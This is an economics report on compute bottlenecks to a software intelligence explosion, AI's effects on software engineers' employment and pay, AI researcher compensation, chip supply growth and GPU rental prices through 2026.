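σ matters so much to AI researchers because of a possible feedback loop called a software intelligence explosion. AI systems that improve AI algorithms could lead to better AI systems, which would improve the algorithms even faster, without any new chips. The most common objection is that experiments need chips, so a fixed number of chips would limit the pace no matter how many AI systems a company used for research.

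When σ is below 1, the production function has such a limit. The next table shows this limit for equal weights, along with the value of experimental compute at that point.

| σ | Fastest possible research, relative to today | Value of experimental compute at that limit, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 11 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 64 times |
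| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 2,048 times |

At the limit, extra engineers add nothing, and all the value of research goes to compute. The table shows that a chip earns less when the shortage of compute is worse, because a low σ gives compute a larger share of the gain but makes the gain itself much smaller.

A study of labour and machinery in American factories estimated σ at about 0.7, and critics of the idea of a software intelligence explosion have used this figure to argue that faster research would soon stall. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research. Factory studies typically cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.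 In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

Forethought also considers what a huge number of excellent researchers could do with today's chips. They could stop failing experiments early, learn more from small ones and make every step of training more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent to these options. Forethought finds a research speedup of less than tenfold implausible and one of less than thirtyfold somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

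This is a judgement about what researchers could achieve, not a measurement, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower limit. For a moderate increase in labour, the disagreement within Forethought's range makes little difference. Ten times as many engineers would make research 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing that each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips doesn't. Forethought argues that progress doesn't depend only on experiments near the size of the largest models, which keep growing. Its evidence is that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of such experiments the world could run must have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument about the world as a whole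 but a weaker one about leading companies, because a company that spends 100 times as much on both its models and its experiments can run as many experiments at a thousandth of full size as it did before.

Both sides also assume that labour and compute are equally scarce today. The limits in the table are for a company that starts with one unit of each. With σ at 0.5, unlimited labour would double that company's output. With the same compute, a company that started with a tenth of a unit of labour could raise its output elevenfold, while one that started with ten units could raise it by only 10 percent. A σ taken from factories therefore can't set a limit for AI research unless we also know how short of compute AI companies already are.

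AI companies pay researchers very well and keep buying chips, which suggests that they are short of both. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was higher in mid-August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This means that agents haven't yet run out of experiments to start, but the count doesn't include the size of the experiments or the number of chips OpenAI had added.

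### The puzzle of what AI companies spend

Spending should be more informative, because if a company chooses its inputs to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research from one percent more of that input. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 67 percent of AI companies' research spending, with a range of 59 to 75 percent. At 67 percent, one percent more compute would add 0.67 percent to research, and one percent more labour would add 0.33 percent.

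These weights give labour a smaller share than the equal weights used so far. With σ at 1, ten times the labour would multiply research output and the value of experimental compute by 2.2 instead of 3.2. Ho and Whitfill conclude that their estimates of the returns to software research should be cut to a third if compute stays fixed, which would put every estimate below the level needed for an explosion.

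Compute's lasting high share of spending is hard to explain if σ is low. When σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending. Chips have become far cheaper per calculation while researchers' pay has not fallen in the same way, so compute's share should have shrunk towards zero. It has stayed high either because σ is above 1, as in Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate, or because companies care about near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive.

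The spending shares also conflict with the view that AI research mainly lacks good people. If a research manager believes that doubling the researchers would speed up progress by 50 percent and doubling the chips by only 18 percent, the company should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute. Ho and Whitfill's central guess is that it spends half as much on researchers as on compute.

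The manager may be wrong. Another explanation is that a company that wants many more top researchers may have to raise pay for those it already has, and new people take time to become useful. The company would then stop hiring while one more researcher was still worth more than their pay, so labour's share of spending would understate what labour adds. AI engineers have neither drawback. If this explanation is right, the first large group of them could add more to research, and raise the value of experimental compute by more, than the spending shares imply.

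### Whether faster research can sustain itself

So far, this report has taken the number of AI engineers as given. If their research makes the next AI engineers better and cheaper, research could keep accelerating by itself, and the effects on pay and the value of chips would arrive much sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress can sustain itself if each one-point gain in capability makes research at least 15 percent more productive. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Raising the index by one point takes a gain of about 15 percent in the efficiency of algorithms. They assume that one percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms one percent more efficient, because both roughly tripled each year in past data. Under that assumption, a 15 percent gain in research productivity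 is enough to produce the next point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported that a model from that period, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only people's own work, which is one part of research. If labour contributes a third, as Ho and Whitfill's shares imply, the gain falls to about 3 percent a point. But these figures are averages over a period when AI agents improved rapidly, and the latest points probably add more than the earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out research passing the threshold soon.

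*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that a single index combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much of that work a chip can do, so it rises as the compute intensity k falls. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

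Suppose AI engineers can supply nine times as much work as a company's human researchers. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 between research tasks, research capacity rises about fourfold if AI can do half of the tasks and tenfold if it can do 90 percent. If people still had to do half of the tasks, even unlimited chips would raise capacity only sixfold. Until AI can do most of the tasks, human researchers who do the rest could become more valuable as AI gets cheaper.

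Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the data are too poor. Estimates of efficiency progress alone differ by a factor of ten.

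Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments, so a shortage of experimental compute could stop an acceleration even if both returns were above 1. Human researchers would gain little from such a shortage, because companies would already have more labour than they could use. Chip owners would gain more, since a chip that runs an AI engineer can run an experiment instead.

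## What has happened to human engineers' jobs and pay

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of software developers in the United States has kept growing, though more slowly than before, and their pay has risen almost as fast as everyone else's. The clearest change is that employers hire fewer beginners. AI is a likely cause, but interest rates also rose in 2022, and a hiring boom in technology ended that year.

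### Why pay can rise for some engineers and fall for others

AI limits pay for the tasks it can do alone, but it can raise the pay of people who decide what to build and check the result. Suppose a customer pays $10,000 for a program that takes 60 hours of coding at $60 an hour and 40 hours of design and checking at $160 an hour. If AI can do the coding for $6 an hour, the coding costs $360 instead of $3,600, and no human coder can charge more than $6 an hour. If the customer still pays $10,000, $9,640 is left for design and checking. Firms competing for people to do that work could then pay them as much as $241 an hour.

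The designers may not keep that gain. If competition cuts the price of the program to $7,000, they can earn at most $166 an hour, and at a price below $6,760 they earn less than before. They could also lose the gain if former coders learn to design or AI becomes able to check its own code.

Pay and employment can move in opposite directions when a technology takes over part of a job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, cite work on this by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If the technology takes over the easy parts, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so pay may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the expert parts, pay may fall.

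### The official figures

The next table compares May 2025 figures from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) with May 2022 figures from the agency's *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023).

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Change in jobs since 2022 | Mean pay, May 2025 | Change in pay since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
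| Software developers | 1,687,890 | +10% | $148,100 | +11% |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | −31% | $105,170 | +2% |
| Web developers | 70,190 | −21% | $98,770 | +13% |
| Software testers | 186,740 | −5% | $111,490 | +5% |
| Data scientists | 262,440 | +64% | $126,800 | +10% |

Mean pay across all American occupations rose 13 percent. Consumer prices rose about 10 percent over the same three years, so developers' real pay hardly changed.

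Computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, lost nearly a third of their jobs, and their real pay fell. That fits the example above, but AI can't fully explain it, because the occupation had already been shrinking for decades. Some employers may also have changed programmers' job titles. Web developers lost a fifth of their jobs, but their average pay rose.

These figures lag behind changes because the Bureau combines six rounds of its survey, collected over three years. The 2025 figures include data from as far back as November 2022 and barely reflect the coding agents that spread in 2025 and 2026. The survey also leaves out the self-employed. Bessen reports a later count of 2.5 million developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. His total is probably higher because it uses a broader definition.

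There is less recent evidence on pay. Advertised wages for software developers rose 2.1 percent in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed.

In August 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its projection of job growth for developers and testers from 15 percent (2024 to 2034) to 10 percent (2025 to 2035). The new projection is still more than three times the average for all occupations.

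### Fewer jobs for beginners

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment by age.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

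The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay changed little with exposure, both for people who stayed at the same firm and for young new hires. However, base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations.

Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude provide some evidence that AI played a part. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them. This did not happen in occupations where people mostly used it to help with their own work, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there.

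The 19 percent figure covers every exposed occupation, including customer service, not just software, and the results are similar when computer occupations are excluded. It may also be too high for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment growth differed by 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early signs, not as a measure of what AI caused.

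Job advertisements also suggest that beginners have done worst. Advertisements for entry-level developers fell 27 percent in four years while senior developers' pay jumped, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code (described in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, Lichtenberg, 2026). On Indeed, all advertisements for developers rose almost 15 percent from February 2025 to June 2026, while those for other work declined. But senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in the year to May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Even after that recovery, there were 27.5 percent fewer developer advertisements than before the pandemic. By November, demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled again, according to *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026).

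A firm can grow while advertising fewer jobs if fewer of its employees leave, which is how developer employment could reach a record in a weak hiring market.

A shortage of beginners also makes average pay misleading. If a firm has three senior engineers each earning $150,000 and a junior earning $90,000, average pay is $135,000. If the junior leaves and the firm doesn't hire another, the average rises to $150,000 without anyone getting a raise.

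### AI, interest rates and the end of a boom

In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used a monthly household survey to study coders of all ages. They counted anyone in an occupation that relies heavily on programming, about 5.7 million people, including database administrators and some scientists as well as software developers. Employment in this group grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards.

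Part of that slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders were growing more slowly. To remove this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept the same share of jobs in each industry. Relative to that benchmark, annual growth in coders' employment fell by about 3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Over three years, this adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs. Most of the people who would have held those jobs would have found other work, so the figure doesn't mean that AI left 500,000 coders unemployed.

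Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages around 2022, though a shift towards experienced workers could hide a fall. They warn against treating the 3 points as a simple effect of AI. That estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the results still pointed the same way, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

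Over-hiring is a good explanation for the first part of the slump. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* (2025) shows that developer vacancies more than doubled in 2022 and then collapsed, the largest boom and bust of any field it examined. An Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive blamed part of the later weakness on overstaffing after the pandemic. Crane and Soto find that total employment in coder-heavy industries is about on its pre-pandemic trend. But an industry-wide correction doesn't explain why coders became a smaller share of the industry's workforce.

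Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and made it more expensive for young technology companies to raise money. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher rates for the decline in young workers' employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between young workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods. But the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

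A tax change is another possible cause. From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for software development, including developers' salaries, over several years. This made developers more expensive to employ, at least in the short run. But Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the change probably mattered less.

Education is harder to rule out. Most AI-exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now entering the workforce. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 to 9 points. This comparison may also remove some of AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks.

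The timing suggests AI mattered more later. Coder employment fell well below Crane and Soto's benchmark only from mid-2024, when the post-pandemic correction should have been largely over. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that young people entering the occupations most exposed to AI have become less likely to find work immediately since November 2023, a pattern unlike earlier business cycles. But Crane and Soto's statistical test dated the break in coder employment to June 2022, before ChatGPT. They suspect the test picked up the end of the pandemic.

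Over-hiring and interest rates probably explain most of the collapse in vacancies in 2022 and 2023, while AI is a better explanation for the continuing shortage of jobs for beginners. The recovery in advertisements since early 2025 doesn't rule out AI as a cause of that shortage. Advertisements recovered most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they had also fallen furthest there, and most of the new developer advertisements were for senior staff.

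### Whether AI has replaced engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has not replaced software engineers. They examined several layoffs that companies or the press had linked to AI and found other causes. The payments company Block, for example, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure when it cut 4,000 jobs. New York State added a box to its mass-layoff forms for employers to tick if AI was involved. By late May 2026, only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

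Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that writing code was never the main constraint. In the studies they cite, developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time on it. Another study followed 100,000 developers and found that AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but software releases by only 30 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap to deciding and delivering, which they don't expect better models to automate. They expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over simpler ones, because a decision that every competitor can delegate to AI no longer gives a company an advantage.

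Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there has been no mass replacement, but a lack of layoffs is weak evidence about demand for engineers. As they point out, firms adjust mainly by hiring less, because firing people is expensive and loses valuable knowledge. The payroll data and the Federal Reserve study both fit that pattern. The layoff forms are also unreliable if employers are reluctant to admit that AI was involved.

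The productivity figures are also consistent with large job losses. If coding takes 61 percent of developers' time and AI does all of it, a team needs only 39 percent as many people for the same work. Demand would have to grow about 2.6-fold to keep everyone employed, compared with 10 percent growth if coding takes 9 percent of their time. If the releases were comparable, even the 30 percent rise in releases would let firms produce the same number with 23 percent fewer developers.

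Their forecast is more open to doubt than their account of the past. One reason they give for keeping people in charge of delivery is that today's AI is too unreliable, but better models could change that. They reply that society can still choose to hold people accountable through laws and professional norms. But accountability may not require many people, since one engineer could sign off on work that once took ten.

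Employers may also be reacting to what they expect AI to do. In a survey of over 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent because of AI they were already using. If those expectations prove wrong, employers could resume some of the lost hiring.

### Why a few AI researchers earn so much

Some AI researchers have received offers far above the official pay figures. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Bloomberg reported that Meta's package for Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models, was worth more than $200 million. These offers are exceptional. American computer and information research scientists, a wider group, earned $153,930 on average in May 2025, slightly less than in 2022, although the official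 survey leaves out many bonuses.

The main economic explanation for these researchers' pay is the amount of compute they direct. If a company spends $1 billion a year on compute and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1 percent less, the improvement is worth $10 million a year. The same idea would save only $10,000 a year at a company that spends $1 million.

A researcher's pay depends on how much better they are than the next person the company could hire. Suppose the best candidate would save a company 3 percent of its budget and the next best 2 percent. If the budget is $1 billion a year, the best candidate is worth $10 million a year more. The same difference is worth $50 million a year to a rival with a $5 billion budget, so the rival can win the bidding with a premium just above $10 million. If several companies have budgets that large, the premium could approach $50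 million.

On this reasoning, paying a researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, would make sense if their advantage over the next candidate were worth 1 percent of a $6.25 billion annual budget. Budgets of that size are plausible, since big technology companies had announced $740 billion of capital spending for 2026 by the time Rogelberg (2026) wrote *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee*. But nobody can measure a researcher's advantage so precisely in advance, and companies may also pay to learn a rival's methods or to attract other researchers.

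Abundant AI researchers could either increase this premium or remove it. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments but people still choose which ones to run, each choice will determine how more compute is used. If the budget triples and the best researcher keeps a 1 percent advantage, the premium also triples. The premium would be even larger if experimental compute limits progress, as the low estimates of σ suggest, because a badly chosen experiment would then waste the scarcest input.

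If AI becomes as good as the best people at choosing experiments, their pay premium disappears however large the compute budget is, because every company with access to the AI could run copies of it instead of bidding for them. Until then, the premium rises only if the compute budget grows faster than the human advantage shrinks. For example, if the budget grows tenfold while the advantage falls from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, the premium halves. Pay at the top will most likely rise first, perhaps for fewer people, then fall if AI catches up with their judgement.

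### What firms spend on compute for each engineer

At some companies, compute already costs more than the people who use it. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, said in April 2026 that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher uses about $150,000 of AI a year, and the top tenth each use more than $1.75 million.

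Catanzaro's remark compares total spending, so it can't establish that AI is more expensive than human workers, though Rogelberg presents it as evidence of that. Catanzaro's team develops AI, so much of its compute probably goes into training and testing models. No number of people could do that work by hand, so its cost doesn't show whether AI is more expensive than a person doing the same job.

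High spending on compute doesn't show that AI has replaced engineers. Suppose two teams each spend $1 million on pay and $2 million on compute. One uses the compute to run agents that do the work of engineers who have left, while the other uses it to run experiments that its engineers design. Cheaper compute would probably lead the first team to employ fewer people and the second to employ more.

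AI can be a good deal on each task even when total spending is high. An agent may do a task for a tenth of what an engineer would cost and still produce a large bill if people use it for thousands of tasks they would never have given an engineer. Some of that use may be worth little. Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, after using leaderboards to encourage employees to use them.

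Companies can also lay off engineers to pay for compute, even if the compute does none of the engineers' work. When Meta planned to lay off about 8,000 people in 2026, it wrote in a memo that the cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making". If those investments are mostly in AI, some employees will have lost their jobs to pay for chips.

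## How fast compute can grow, and what chip rents have done

A chip can rent for as much as an engineer earns only while there are too few chips to do all the work that pays that well. High rents encourage manufacturers to make more chips and AI companies to get more out of each one, so rents stay high only while both efforts lag behind demand. Dwarkesh Patel thinks leading AI companies' compute, which triples each year, is growing too slowly to offset how much more useful AI becomes. He expects compute to get more expensive until manufacturing speeds up.

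### Three sources of new chips

Patel's figure is the product of three yearly growth rates:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3

Manufacturers print chips on silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced factories used to make mostly phone and computer chips, but AI chips have become a growing share of their output.

That takeover is the largest of the three sources and will run out first. Patel expects AI's share of N3, an advanced manufacturing process at Taiwan's TSMC, to rise from 60 to 86 percent by the end of 2027. That would give AI only 43 percent more wafers, and taking the rest of N3 would add another 16 percent. Once AI's share stops rising, the other two sources together give growth of about 1.7 times a year (1.4 × 1.2).

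These rates are for world production, but one company can grow faster by outbidding others for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both companies grew fourfold a year and the world's stock kept tripling, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

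### Why manufacturers can't simply make more

Better chips arrive in steps. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year between 2023 and 2025. The gain was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Patel's 1.4 measures something slightly different, since it has to mean computing per wafer for his multiplication to work.

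New factories need lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in early 2026 that ASML could make about 70 a year and would reach only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even if it expanded aggressively.

He calculates how much compute that allows. Making enough of Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, to fill a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two million passes of a wafer through an EUV machine. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Those machines cost around $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the data centre, so buyers could easily pay more for them. ASML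 has difficulty making more because its suppliers produce parts such as near-perfect mirrors in small numbers with very specialised staff, and many of those suppliers don't believe forecasts of demand growth.

Chip makers had 250 to 300 EUV machines before 2026 and should have about 700 by the end of 2030. That is growth of about 20 percent a year, which matches Dwarkesh Patel's yearly growth factor of 1.2. Compute could probably grow somewhat faster than this, because newer machines also process more wafers per hour.

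Making AI chips in older factories would add less computing power than the chips' rated speeds suggest. A Blackwell chip is rated to do two or three times as many calculations as a chip from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. But Dylan Patel says the gap can reach 20-fold when the chips run large models quickly. These models are spread over many chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Weaker chips from an old factory would need more of these slow connections. Patel still thinks manufacturers might make them if compute became valuable enough, so very high rents could add some supply.

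Memory is a more immediate problem. The memory in AI chips takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. New factories take about two years to complete, so Dylan Patel expects little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, much of the extra memory for AI has to come from supply that would otherwise go into phones and computers. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 as memory prices rose.

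Electricity is easier to get because there are many ways to generate it, including ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. It is also a small part of the cost of computing. Dylan Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100-hour from $1.40 to about $1.50.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's estimates put the world's growth somewhat below threefold.

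| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |

Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had reported no Rubin sales by July 2026.

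Capacity to run agents grew faster, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them. Agents reread so much of their own work that their speed often depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory rather than how fast it calculates. In the formulas used here, the number of chips, K, grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 has the same effect as a fall in compute intensity, k.

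The 2.5-fold annual growth in sales also depends on money, so it could slow even if the factories kept up. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Multiplied by the 45 percent annual rise in performance per dollar, before adjusting for inflation, that gives almost exactly 2.5-fold growth. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Three more years of 70 percent growth would take it to nearly $5 trillion.

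Demand may be growing faster than any of these figures. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. But the tenfold figure comes mainly from counts of tokens that companies had already processed, so existing chips must have been able to handle them. Idle capacity, smaller models and better software presumably made up the difference. The gap between the two rates is therefore a poor measure of unmet demand, as Epoch AI partly acknowledges.

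### Efficiency as a second source of supply

Software that halves the computing needed for an hour of engineering adds as many AI engineers as doubling the number of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a much faster fall than the average.

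*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of 5- to 10-fold a year. The results depend heavily on the test. An earlier study it cites found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

These price falls include the effect of cheaper chips and any change in AI companies' profit margins. Dividing them by 1.49, to account for the 49 percent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, avoids counting better chips twice. If margins stayed the same, k fell about 8.7-fold a year on Roodman and Bye's estimate and 3.4-fold at the bottom of the lower range. Even the smaller fall exceeds the 2.5-fold growth in chips.

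The improvement is probably slower for engineering than for benchmarks. A small, cheap model can learn to answer a fixed set of short questions, but the best models still fail at whole engineering jobs. Companies also don't use all of the gain to cut costs, because they often switch to a better model that uses more computing.

### What these rates do to rents

The rent formula derived earlier, r ∝ (D/K)<sup>1/η</sup> · k<sup>1/η − 1</sup>, combines both sources of supply. The table holds D (demand at an unchanged price) constant while K grows 2.5-fold. It shows the rent and the value of an hour of engineering after one year, as percentages of their starting levels.

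| η | Rent: no change in k | Rent: k falls 3.4-fold | Rent: k falls 8.7-fold | Value of an engineer-hour: k falls 8.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 63% | 117% | 187% | 21% |
| 4 | 80% | 199% | 403% | 46% |

If η is 1, demand has to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep the chip rent from falling. If η is 0.5, better software makes the rent fall much further, though other uses for chips would keep it well above 2 percent of its starting level. If η is 2, the rent rises even without growth in demand, while an hour of engineering loses about four fifths of its value.

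If AI's share of wafers stops rising after 2027 and the chip supply grows only 1.7-fold a year, high rents become easier to sustain. With η at 1 and no new demand, the rent would then fall by about 40 percent a year instead of 60 percent. The formula assumes that AI does nearly all engineering, which isn't yet true, and that η stays constant as supply multiplies. So the table is best read as a guide to direction, especially in the columns with large efficiency gains.

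### Rents from 2023 to the end of 2026

H100 rents fell steeply during the first years of the AI boom and recovered only partly in 2026.

| Date | Chip | Kind of price | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak, around 2023 | H100 | Rental rate | Over 8.00 |
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract | 1.70 |
| 17 December 2025 | H100 | Rental index | 2.10 |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract | 2.35 |
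| 16 October 2026 | H100 | Completed rentals | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | Advertised on-demand rate | 3.53 |
| 28 November 2026 | H100 | "Implied" rental price | 2.95 |
| 28 November 2026 | H200 | "Implied" rental price | 6.88 |
| 28 November 2026 | B200 | "Implied" rental price | 9.52 |
| 28 November 2026 | B300 | "Implied" rental price | 10.85 |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis. The early peak and the December figure, which originated with the data company Silicon Data, come from Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. The October prices are from EconoTimes, and the last four are from its article *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips.

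The rise from $1.70 to $2.35 is the most reliable change in the table because both prices are for the same kind of contract. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also arranges some of those deals and sells market data, so it has a financial interest in the market. But Epoch AI also reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year.

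The other prices differ partly because they measure different things. The October index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals and covers only neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. The advertised rate that week was the middle price among 36 listings from 34 providers, whether or not anyone rented at those prices. Customers without a long commitment also usually pay more per hour. The difference between $2.35 in March and $3.53 in October therefore doesn't mean that rents rose by half. Estimates of when the recovery began also differ. SemiAnalysis puts the low point for one-year contracts in October 2025, while Dwarkesh Patel puts the low point for spot prices in February 2026.

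The November figures are the weakest evidence. EconoTimes doesn't name the index or explain how it calculated an "implied" price. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, yet its rent was 2.3 times as high and rose 14.7 percent in one week. Agents' need for memory could explain some of that premium, but so could a small number of trades. In the same week, the H100 rose 2.1 percent and the B200 rose 4.7 percent, while the B300 fell 5.7 percent.

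One large deal gives a rough check on rents for the newer chips. Dwarkesh Patel cites reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11.20 per chip-hour. In July he put that at roughly twice the spot price, which implies a spot price of about $5.60 at the time. If the November figures are even approximately right, Blackwell rents rose much more than H100 rents in the second half of the year.

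These prices also show that old chips have uses besides running agents. In the Nvidia test described earlier, a GB300 ran about 41 times as many agents as an H200. In November, the B300, a close relative of the GB300, rented for only 1.6 times as much as an H200. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for H200s if running large agents were the best use for them. SemiAnalysis notes that Hopper chips, which include the H200, can still be the best value for training models.

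### Why rents rose

The best explanation for the rise in rents is that chips are being used for more valuable work. The world's stock of AI compute more than doubled while rents rose, so demand must have grown faster than supply. If a shortage of chips had been the only cause, customers would have paid more for the same amount of computing or less. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion a quarter later, and SemiAnalysis names coding agents and AI-generated video as two main sources of new demand.

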